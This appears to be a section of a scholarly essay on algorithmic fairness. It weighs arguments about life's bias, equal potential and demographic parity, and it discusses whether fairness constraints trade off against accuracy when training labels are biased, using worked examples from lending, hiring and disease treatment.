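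They also ask whether life's bias between whole groups can ever be just. If two groups start out equal and one makes worse choices on average, the cause must be something its members are not responsible for. They reply with two examples of bias that may be just. On some views, parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the custom gives some cultures an advantage. It also seems just to spend more on health care for a population with a higher inherited risk of disease. But the second example involves groups that differ from birth, and the rule applies only to groups with equal potential. For a luck egalitarian who assumes equal potential, then, almost all of life's bias between groups is unjust, so limiting the rule to unjust bias excludes almost no cases.

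The rule has trouble even with simpler cases than the ones Hertweck and colleagues use against it. Suppose bedtime stories give group A a just lead of eight points in ability, and the tests exaggerate it to ten. The rule requires equal rates because the tests are biased, although correcting the two-point error would be enough. Now suppose the groups differ in potential, but extra support has made them equally able, and the tests understate one group's ability. The original rule requires equal rates in this case, but the extended rule does not.

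### The disease counterexample

Hertweck and colleagues test the extended rule in cases without measurement bias. The first is a case in which the rule requires equal rates but morality does not:

1. Everyone has the same innate risk of a severe congenital disorder that causes great pain and shortens life. The groups are therefore equal in potential.
2. The risk rises if the mother breathes certain pollutants during pregnancy. Because of discrimination, mothers in the green group are poorer and more often live near the factories that emit them. This is unjust life's bias.
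3. As a result, the disorder is more common in the green group than in the orange group.
4. A therapy during pregnancy cures the disorder but gives the child recurrent migraines, so it is worth having only for a child who would otherwise be ill.
5. A model predicts without error which children will have the disorder.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 green children and 20 of 1,000 orange children would have the condition, and the model selects exactly these 60 for treatment. If it had to select 30 from each group instead, ten green children would go without a cure and ten orange children would get migraines from treatment they didn't need.

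Hertweck and colleagues conclude that nobody has a claim against the perfect model, because any departure from its decisions would harm someone and make no child better off. The utilitarian argument that equal rates lower total welfare is weaker, since it would also permit harming some people for the greater benefit of others.

The counterexample refutes a rule that is supposed to hold everywhere, but it depends on dating potential from conception, as Hertweck and colleagues do. If potential were dated from birth, the pollution would already have made the groups unequal and the rule would not apply.

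The disease case has less force against equal rates in hiring. Even if a company predicts ability perfectly, the candidates it rejects would still want a different decision. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many outcomes do not benefit everyone who receives them. A student may struggle at a university that is too demanding, and a parolee who reoffends may return to prison with a worse record. These examples show that the disease case is not an isolated exception, but a narrower rule that requires equal rates only for benefits everyone wants would still hold.

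### The flood counterexample

The second case runs the other way, and Hertweck and colleagues admit that it is less robust. Morality seems to require equal rates although the rule's conditions are absent:

1. A flood hits a region where most orange people live in a dense city and most green people live in its suburbs.
2. A rescue drone is more likely to save someone in the city. A model that maximises the number of lives saved sends most drones there, and an orange person is perhaps ten times as likely to survive.
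3. Everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody should answer with their life for living in a less dense area.
4. A person's chance of rescue should therefore not depend on their group.
5. The groups need not have equal potential, since people may be born with different dispositions to live in cities. Nor need there be any injustice, since a mild preference for neighbours from one's own group can separate two groups over time.

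Hertweck and colleagues accept that saving more lives also matters morally and think the best policy lies between equalising rates and maximising rescues.

The premises do not quite imply equal rates for the two groups. Premise 3 is about where people live, so it supports equal chances for city and suburban residents rather than for orange and green residents. Suppose the city has 900 orange and 100 green residents, and the suburbs have the reverse. Rescuers could save 5% of each group in the suburbs, and all 100 green residents and 140 orange residents in the city. Both groups would have a rescue rate of 14.5%, but the rate would be 24% in the city and 5% in the suburbs.

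The flood case also changes if the construct is need, because everyone in the flood then has the same value of it. WAE therefore holds in its original form, and the problem is that the model predicts successful rescues instead of need. Seen this way, the flood still counts against requiring a past injustice to justify equal rates, but it fits the older idea that equal rates are appropriate when groups are equal in what matters for the decision.

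### The benefit of a decision and the claim to it

Both counterexamples depend on how a decision affects the people who receive it. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, add this to the framework as a **utility space**, which follows the decision space and contains the net benefit or harm of a prediction for the person concerned. They also apply the potential, construct and observed spaces to the target as well as the features, so a biased appraisal score can be a faulty label for an employee's quality.

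Sometimes the benefit depends only on the decision. Any sufficiently qualified applicant gains from a job interview, though an unemployed one may gain more. In other cases the benefit also depends on the construct. For example, treatment helps only people who are ill, and a loan can harm someone who cannot repay it.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Baumann, 2025), includes a lending example with illustrative values. A loan is worth +10 to an applicant who repays it and −5 to one who defaults. A refusal is worth −1 to someone who would have repaid and 0 to someone who would not. Now suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 80 in A and 60 in B would repay, and the bank knows exactly which ones.

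| | Loans to A and B | Average benefit in A | Average benefit in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone who would repay | 80 and 60 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Lend at equal rates | 70 and 70 | 6.9 | 5.5 |

Equal rates make both groups worse off. Group A loses ten good loans, and group B gains ten loans that end in default.

A further question is who has a moral claim to the benefit. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) describes such a claim as a moral consideration that justifies inequality. In Baumann's example, the bank's stakeholders decide that only people who would repay have a claim. Among people who would repay, the perfect predictor gives an average benefit of 10 in both group A and group B, while equal rates give 8.6 in A and 10 in B.

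*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) turns this into a general condition. It uses the term *claim differentiator*, J, for the characteristic that determines who has equal claims. If U is the benefit to the person, an egalitarian requires

E(U | J = j, Z = 0) = E(U | J = j, Z = 1),

for the relevant values j. If everyone has an equal claim and the benefit depends only on the decision, this becomes demographic parity. If people with the same label have equal claims, and each outcome is worth the same in both groups, it becomes equalized odds. The choice of J does not remove the problem of faulty labels, however. Someone who bases claims on repayment but has only biased repayment records will compare the wrong people.

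Weerts and colleagues conclude that life's bias can justify demographic parity when the groups have equal potential, their realised differences are unjust and a positive prediction benefits everyone who gets it. The disease case is not a counterexample to this narrower rule. They accept that injustice can also change what people are owed. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) reports a similar view from Lazar and Stone, that a gap in false positive rates matters more when the disadvantaged group faces deeper background injustice.

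A measure that describes a fair outcome may still be bad to enforce. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and Weerts and colleagues think fairness measures are especially prone to this. If biased managers lower every appraisal score in one group by about the same amount, a lower threshold for that group corrects the error. But suppose a disease is equally common in two groups and harder to detect in one, because its members more often have no symptoms. Equal treatment rates would then require doctors to treat more people in that group without knowing which are ill. Weerts and colleagues also doubt that a correction at the hiring stage achieves much substantive equality, because it comes after years of unequal education and an interview does not guarantee fair treatment in the rest of the selection process.

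Hertweck, Heitz and Loi later gave group measures a more modest role in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024). A theory of justice defines what each individual should receive, and real systems always depart from this. Group measures help to check whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups. On this view, the perfect disease model needs no group test because every child already gets the right treatment. In hiring, someone still has to decide whether the ideal distribution of jobs follows ability or potential.

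### When to level the playing field

Friedler and colleagues approach that choice through Roemer's question of when in a person's life society should level the playing field. If a decision is made while society should still be levelling it, the decision-maker should assume WAE. If the decision comes later, when only a person's own efforts should count, WYSIWYG may be the right choice.

The answer can also fall between the two. Suppose the ten-point gap in CV scores built up as follows, and that a gap, once it arises, neither grows nor shrinks by itself:

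| Stage | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| Conception | 0 |
| Start of school | 3 |
| Age 18 | 7 |
| Job application | 8 |
| CV score | 10 |

If society should level the field until the age of 18, the company should discount the seven points that arose before then and the two points of measurement error, which leaves one point. If levelling should stop when children start school, five points remain. The company should remove the whole gap only if levelling should continue up to the job application. The extended rule doesn't allow partial corrections, since it either requires equal rates or does not.

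The 2016 scheme can also represent potential. Friedler and colleagues describe a college that wants to admit people with high innate potential, and they define its construct space as containing intelligence and diligence *at birth*. But the scheme then treats everything that happens between birth and the application form as a single distortion, so the college could not use it to tell whether its test was inaccurate or its applicants had been poorly schooled.

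Choosing any date before the application also requires separating circumstances from choices, which is difficult because upbringing affects how hard people try. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) considers ranking candidates only against others from the same circumstances. A company could then identify the best candidates from poor families and the best from rich ones, but could not compare candidates across the two groups. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) argues that the events of a life usually have several causes, so society has to negotiate who is responsible for which of them. Judging everyone by present achievement avoids that negotiation, but *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) objects that a uniform academic standard perpetuates racial inequality as long as educational opportunities are unequal.

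### Whether innate potential is a coherent notion

In a passage that Hertweck and colleagues (2021) quote, Rawls denies that native endowments are "fixed natural assets with a constant capacity". A person could develop many abilities, and social conditions determine which few they do develop. On this account, potential is a range of possible results and may have no single level.

Suppose Eva would reach an ability of 8 at a small school and 5 at a large one, while Max would reach 6 at the small school and 7 at the large one. Which of them has more potential depends on which school we take as the standard. The phrase "without life's bias" has the same difficulty, because everyone grows up in some circumstances. Hertweck and colleagues call the potential space purely descriptive, and contrast it with the "world as it should and could be" that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The ability Eva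 would reach at each school is a matter of fact, but choosing which school to use as the standard is at least partly a value judgement.

The notion of innate potential works better for groups than for individuals. Someone can claim that two groups would have the same distribution of abilities in any circumstances they shared, without ranking Eva and Max. This claim is strong, but it makes sense and can have evidence for or against it. For example, a gap that shrinks when the groups' schools become more alike would be evidence for it. The claim may be true of sales ability and false of a disease with a genetic cause. A company still could not use it to pick candidates by their potential, because every record of a candidate was made after years of upbringing.

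Baumann's thesis shows the errors that can arise when technical work uses the notion. One chapter, reprinted from a 2023 paper with four co-authors, defines *historical bias* as a dependence on a protected attribute that in principle should not exist, such as the gap in average income between men and women. It acknowledges that calling this a bias presupposes equal potential. But it treats "life bias" as another name for historical bias, which erases the distinction between life's bias and *unjust* life's bias. It also holds that under WYSIWYG, differences between individuals are legitimate sources of inequality. That does not follow from WYSIWYG, since a perfectly accurate CV can record the effects of an unjust upbringing.

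The chapter presents a program that generates artificial data with chosen biases. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) bases its experiments on that program and combines historical bias and measurement bias in the label, because the two are mathematically equivalent in the program. Combining them is reasonable for studying how models respond to the data, but the two biases still need different remedies.

A company can often ask a narrower question that does not involve potential. In the internship case, it needs to know how well the candidates in B would sell if they had received the same training as those in A, which it could find out by training some of them.

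## Accuracy and fairness when the test labels are themselves biased

Suppose the company that hires salespeople trains its model on managers' old appraisals, and the managers marked everyone in group B too low. If the company raises B's predicted scores to correct for this, the predictions will match the appraisals less well but match real ability better. An analyst who has only the appraisals will report that making the model fairer made it less accurate.

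Researchers call this loss the *fairness–accuracy trade-off*, and many regard it as unavoidable. A fairness constraint rules out some classifiers, and the best remaining classifier cannot make fewer errors than the best classifier overall. This argument holds as long as the same labels are used to choose the classifier and to count its errors, but it does not apply to errors measured against the construct.

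### A loss on the records, a gain on the construct

In the first invented example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, 300 of whom reoffend. Police record 240 of the reoffenders in A and 150 in B. The table compares three models. The last two flag 300 people in each group, so both satisfy demographic parity.

| Model | Accuracy on the records (Y) | Accuracy on reoffending (Y') |
|---|---|---|
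| Flags everyone with a record | 100% | 89.5% |
| Flags everyone who reoffended | 89.5% | 100% |
| Flags everyone with a record, then random others up to 300 per group | 89.5% | about 82% |

The second and third models are both 10.5 points less accurate than the first when measured against the records. When measured against actual reoffending, the second is 10.5 points more accurate than the first, but the third is about 7 points less accurate, because only about 31 of the 210 extra people it flags are hidden reoffenders. Equalising the groups' rates therefore improves accuracy on reoffending only if the features still identify the right individuals.

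### When one group's features are less informative

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace the trade-off to the features. In their construct space, each person has a true feature, such as ability, and a true label. The observed space contains a possibly noisy version of the feature, such as an exam score, and the noise may differ by group and by label. For simplicity, they assume that the observed label equals the true one, so their main analysis excludes label bias. They also assume unlimited data, equal numbers of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0 in each group, and no trade-off in the construct space.

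The fairness test is **equal opportunity**, which requires the two groups to have the same false negative rate but, unlike equalized odds, allows their false positive rates to differ.

The central idea is *separability*, or how well the observed features tell a group's two classes apart. If P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of scores among the group's people with Y = 0 and Y = 1, separability is their Chernoff information:

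C(P₀, P₁) = −min over u between 0 and 1 of log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u.

C is larger when the two distributions overlap less, and the best classifier's error rate is at most e^(−C). For bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1, C is one eighth of the squared distance between the two averages.

In their worked example, qualified people average 4 on an exam in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group, here called A, and 1 in the disadvantaged group, B. Separability is 16/8 = 2 in A and 9/8 in B. The best cut-off for each group lies midway between its two averages, at 2 for A and 2.5 for B. (The paper prints 1.5 for B, which is a slip.) The error rates follow from the normal distribution:

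| | Cut-off | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, most accurate | 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| B, most accurate | 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| B, matched to A | 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 90.9% |
| A, matched to B | 2.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 96.3% |

The most accurate classifiers fail equal opportunity, because the exam misses qualified people in B almost three times as often as in A. The user can lower B's cut-off or raise A's, but either change makes the classifier less accurate for the group it affects. Dutta and colleagues prove that this trade-off occurs whenever separability differs between the groups. If separability is equal, the best classifiers for the two groups are also fair, at least in terms of the error exponents they use to approximate error rates.

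They call a mapping from construct to observation unbiased if both groups are equally separable in the observed data. This differs from the earlier meanings of bias. An exam that took two points off everyone in B would leave separability unchanged and count as unbiased, since a cut-off two points lower for B would undo the damage. A college that had to use the same cut-off for everyone could not make this correction.

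### Ideal distributions and better features

Dutta and colleagues then prove that there are always *ideal distributions* on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate one. They keep A's best classifier and reshape B's two distributions until B is as separable as A. In the example, this only requires moving the average score of B's unqualified people from 1 to 0. A cut-off of 2 is then best for B, with an accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 90.9% on the actual scores.

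They read the ideal distributions either as what an equally informative exam would have produced or as a candidate for the construct space itself. The second reading assumes that A's scores are already as informative as the construct. There is also more than one solution, so they suggest choosing the one closest to the given data.

The proof shows that a world without the trade-off is possible, but not that the data came from such a world. The same reshaping would also justify other cut-offs. For example, if B's averages were −1 and 3, B would be exactly as separable as A, and the best cut-off would be 1. On B's actual scores, a cut-off of 1 accepts half of the unqualified people.

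The loss of accuracy is also real in this example, because we assume the labels are correct. The 15.9% of unqualified people in B who pass at a cut-off of 2 really are unqualified. A college might accept this loss to avoid overlooking qualified people in B, but it could not attribute the loss to errors in the records.

The college can collect better features. A new feature improves a group's separability if and only if it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. Dutta and colleagues add a second test for B, independent of the first, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. This raises B's separability from 9/8 to 10/8. By the same kind of calculation as before, B's best accuracy rises from 93.3% to 94.3%, and its accuracy under equal opportunity rises from 90.9% to 92.7%.

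Extra tests could burden the group that is already worse off. Dutta and colleagues reply that job applicants and patients often want to be assessed more closely; a candidate may prefer an interview to being judged on a CV. They add that an institution can collect the new feature for everyone. But if the feature is just as informative about A, both groups gain and a difference in separability can remain.

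### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study faulty labels directly. They ask when imposing a fairness constraint on biased data leads an algorithm to the classifier that is best on the true data.

They assume that the best classifier selects the same share of each group and is wrong about a proportion η of each, with errors falling at random. The groups therefore have the same true base rate, which is WAE for the label. A share r of all people belong to the disadvantaged group B. Three things can go wrong with B's data:

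- The data keep only a share β₊ of the people who are truly positive.
- They keep only a share β₋ of the people who are truly negative.
- Labellers mark a share ν of the remaining positives as negative.

With unlimited data, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The algorithm rejects everyone if the first condition fails and accepts everyone if the second fails. When B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both conditions hold however severe the bias is.

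An invented company has 3,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, and half of each group look promising on paper. Of the promising applicants, 80% are truly suitable, compared with 20% of the others, so η is 0.2. Managers have wrongly recorded half of B's suitable applicants as unsuitable. Only 200 of B's 500 promising applicants therefore have a positive label, so an algorithm that minimises errors against the records rejects everyone in B.

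Equal opportunity forbids this unless the company also rejects everyone in A, which would cause 1,750 errors against the records. Selecting the promising applicants in both groups causes only 950 errors and satisfies equal opportunity, because it selects 80% of the people with a positive label in each group.

| | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on true suitability | Suitable people in B selected |
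|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 78.75% | 72.5% | 0% |
| With equal opportunity | 76.25% | 80% | 80% |

The company did not need to know how many labels were wrong. The method relied on the accurate data on A, so B must not be too large. If managers had mislabelled 90% of B's suitable people and B made up more than about 42% of the applicants, the algorithm would have rejected everyone.

Other methods succeed less widely. Re-weighting here means counting B's positive labels more heavily until B's share of positives matches A's.

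| Method | Positives missing from B's data | Positives mislabelled | Both, with negatives also missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
| Re-weighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails when suitable people are mislabelled as negative, because selecting them counts as a false positive. Re-weighting can fail when two errors in the data offset each other. Suppose a quarter of each group is suitable, so that group B has 60 suitable and 180 unsuitable people. If the data omit two thirds of the unsuitable people and mislabel half of the suitable ones, 30 of the remaining 120 people have a positive label. That is still a quarter, so re-weighting makes no correction.

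Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity. They are right to do so when positive examples are missing, because the best classifier then selects a smaller share of B in the biased data. But when labellers only mislabel people, the best classifier still selects equal shares of both groups, so the company in the example could have used demographic parity with the same result.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives conditions under which demographic parity, too, recovers the best classifier. When mislabelling is the only bias, these reduce to the condition for equal opportunity, ν < (1 − 2η) / [2r(1 − η)]. As printed, the theorem also implies recovery in a case where Blum and Stangl show that the best classifier violates parity on the biased data. It seems to need the further condition that group B's positives and negatives remain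 in the data at the same rate.

For equal opportunity, Sharma and Deshpande prove that the two original conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also relax the assumptions about the data, for example by letting the error rate vary from person to person or letting the classifier abstain in uncertain cases. They call the bias models they use "simplistic" and unable to represent historical and social bias truthfully.

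The assumption most likely to fail is that labellers mislabel suitable people at random. Suppose the managers had mislabelled the same number of people in B, 250, but only promising ones, perhaps because they saw them as rivals. Of the 250 people in B who kept a positive label, 150 would be promising and 100 would not. The best classifier, which selects the promising applicants, would then select 60% of the people labelled positive in B and 80% in A, which violates equal opportunity.

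### Experiments with added bias

*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan) tests the accuracy-fairness trade-off by simulation. Each simulated person has features, a protected attribute, an unbiased label and a biased label derived from the unbiased one. A parameter controls the amount of label bias. The unbiased label is independent of the protected attribute, so WAE holds by construction.

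They trained classifiers with fairness constraints of different strengths on simulated data modelled on COMPAS. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels, but more accurate when measured against the unbiased labels.

This can look circular, because the simulator makes the groups equal and the evaluation then favors models that treat them as equal. Wick and colleagues answer that the result was not guaranteed, because a classifier that decides at random is also fair. The third model in the first table supports their answer, since it satisfied demographic parity but lost accuracy on both labels.

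They also proposed a training method that penalizes unequal average predictions on a large set of people without labels. They report that it can overcome selection bias in the training set, unlike the other methods they tested. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected that the method relies on the unlabelled data being fair, and that all the experiments used synthetic data. The meta-review accepted the paper for its ideas but called its experimental validation weak.

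Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, came closer to real data. They chose real datasets with little discrimination, treated these as the fair world, and added bias only to the training data. To bias the labels they began with a numerical score S, such as an exam grade, and computed

S_b = S − β × A × scale + noise,

where A is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the other, β sets the strength of the bias, and the scale is half the range of the scores. A threshold then turns S_b into a pass or a fail. If grades run from 0 to 20 and β is 0.2, everyone in the disadvantaged group loses two points before the noise. With a pass mark of 10, students who earned an 11 are recorded as failing.

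Legast and colleagues also removed people from the training data, either at random or with a higher chance of removal for low scorers. On test data without the added bias, they found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, or between individual and group fairness. How well a bias-reduction method worked depended on the type of bias. These results matter for earlier research because seven of the nine comparisons they discuss trained and tested the methods on the same biased data.

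### Bias that people produced

Human judgement may not follow a formula such as a two-point penalty. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, therefore built a dataset with two labels for each person. They took existing records showing which high school students had passed an exam, and asked participants to estimate the students' performance from short descriptions. The exam results serve as the fair labels and the participants' estimates as the biased ones. The estimates were biased against men.

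A researcher can train on the estimates and test on the exam results. According to Legast and colleagues, preliminary experiments of this kind showed that some methods that did well against the biased labels did worse against the fair ones, and a later benchmark had the same result. Ranking methods by their results on biased labels can therefore mislead, even when nobody programmed the bias.

Lenders and Calders describe the fair labels as those that people "actually deserve". That is reasonable if the construct is passing this exam, but if it is what a student knows, the exam result is itself an observed label that poor teaching or unfair marking could distort.

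### The assumed shape of the bias

Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, examine what such studies assume about bias. They use the *fair-world framework*, in which each person has a fair probability of a positive label, and a biasing process turns it into the observed probability. In this framework, a model is fair if it is accurate about the fair world, whether or not it passes a group fairness test.

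They state five assumptions common in fairness research. One is that a decision-maker can correct for bias by giving each group its own threshold. Another is that any improvement in accuracy within a single group is also an improvement in the fair world. They prove that each assumption implies a slightly different version of the same claim, that bias preserves the ranking of people within a group. Under this claim, bias can move a whole group down but cannot put a weaker member above a stronger one.

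Their example concerns the chance of obtaining a PhD, given the number of languages a person speaks:

| Languages | Not religious, fair and observed | Religious, fair | Religious, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% | 2% |

A 2% threshold on the observed chances excludes religious people with two languages, whose fair chance is 3%, but includes non-religious people with a fair chance of 2%. Lowering the threshold to 1% for religious people selects exactly those whose fair chance is at least 2%.

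This works because the bias did not put the religious person with one language above the others. Suppose instead that universities discriminated only against religious people with three languages, so that the observed chances were 1%, 3% and 0.5%. Any threshold low enough to include religious people with three languages would then also include those with one, whose fair chance is only 1%.

Favier and Calders think real bias often works this way. A hiring model that favours men may favour a man who writes about himself as "he" over one who writes "I", because the first is easier to identify as a man. The bias towards men then puts the second man at a disadvantage.

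Their result also covers much of the evidence above. When labellers mislabel B's positives at random, each member's observed chance of a positive label is 1 − ν times the true chance, so the ranking within B stays the same. Sharma and Deshpande show that this also holds when people are missing from the data. Legast and colleagues' penalty preserves the ranking too, apart from the noise. These studies therefore give little information about bias that affects some members of a group more than others.

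Favier and Calders argue that if bias preserves rankings within each group, finding a fair model only requires finding the right threshold for each group, and many elaborate methods are unnecessary. They cite experiments by Goethals and colleagues in which several such methods changed the ranking within groups, often for no evident reason. Changing the ranking contradicts the assumptions that are supposed to justify these methods.

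In the PhD example, religious people obtain fewer PhDs because many do not apply, so the records may be accurate. The fair probabilities describe a society without the pressure not to apply, which is a form of life's bias in the terms of Hertweck and colleagues. A model that is accurate about that society will be wrong about who obtains a PhD in this one. Anyone who reports accuracy in a fair world therefore needs to specify which kind of bias that world leaves out.

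### Mapping data to a fictitious world

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) calls its ideal world "fictitious and normatively desired" (FiND). In this world, a protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, directly or through other features. Under the paper's assumptions, the outcome is therefore independent of the group, as it is under WAE. Base rates are then equal, so the impossibility results about competing fairness tests do not apply.

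No data exist from that world, so they approximate it with two existing methods that use a causal graph of the real world. Both methods move people to the corresponding place in another distribution. For example, a Black applicant at the 30th percentile of debt among Black applicants gets the debt level at the 30th percentile among white applicants.

A simulation of credit applications generated data for both the real world and the FiND world. Models were trained on the real-world data with increasingly strong fairness constraints. The fairer models performed worse on real-world test data but better on FiND test data, and they also performed better on test data transformed by either method.

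They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. The table shows results for models without a fairness constraint, each trained and tested on one version of the data. Performance is measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random approved applicant above a random rejected one.

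| Data | Gap in positive predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.1 points | 0.716 |
| Transformed, first method | 1.1 points | 0.712 |
| Transformed, second method | 0.6 points | 0.713 |

The gap almost disappears, and Leininger and colleagues describe the three AUCs as similarly high. But the figures come from different test labels, so the rows do not compare models on the same task. The transformation removed the difference between the groups from the training and test data, and a model trained on transformed data will do well on both accuracy and fairness when its test data has been transformed too.

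The method therefore depends on the claim that the whole approval gap is unjust. Leininger and colleagues treat every causal path from race to approval as unjust in this study, but they acknowledge that other researchers consider some paths legitimate. The method also needs a correct causal graph, and theirs contains only a handful of variables. The label is also limited because it records whether a lender approved the loan, not whether the applicant could repay it. A bank that cares about repayment would have to define a different ideal world, and it could check part of that world against later defaults.

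### What a chosen bias can prove

The theorems and simulations refute the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy, because a single counterexample is enough, even a constructed one. They also give researchers a reason to distrust any ranking of fairness methods based only on labels they suspect of bias.

They cannot show that a particular dataset resembles the counterexample. For example, the records of the company with 4,000 applicants would look the same if the managers had made no mistakes and B really had 250 suitable people instead of 500. Equal opportunity would select the same applicants, and accuracy on the records would still fall from 78.75% to 76.25%, but this would be a loss of true accuracy because the records would be correct. Wick and colleagues accept this limit and tell practitioners to reject their conclusions wherever their assumptions do not hold.

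The results also depend on the choice of fair data. Legast and colleagues selected datasets with little discrimination, so their findings apply best to tasks in which the groups would be nearly equal without the bias. If the fair data contained a real difference between groups and the added bias were small, demographic parity could reduce accuracy on both the fair and the biased labels, because it would remove the real difference along with the bias.

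A stronger test would use a second measure of the construct and a bias that no researcher designed. The health-cost data of Obermeyer and colleagues would allow such a test. An analyst could train models on cost with and without a fairness constraint, then count how many patients with several chronic conditions each model selected. Unlike a simulation with WAE built in, this test could produce evidence against the constraint, for example if the constrained model selected more Black patients but not the ones with several chronic conditions.
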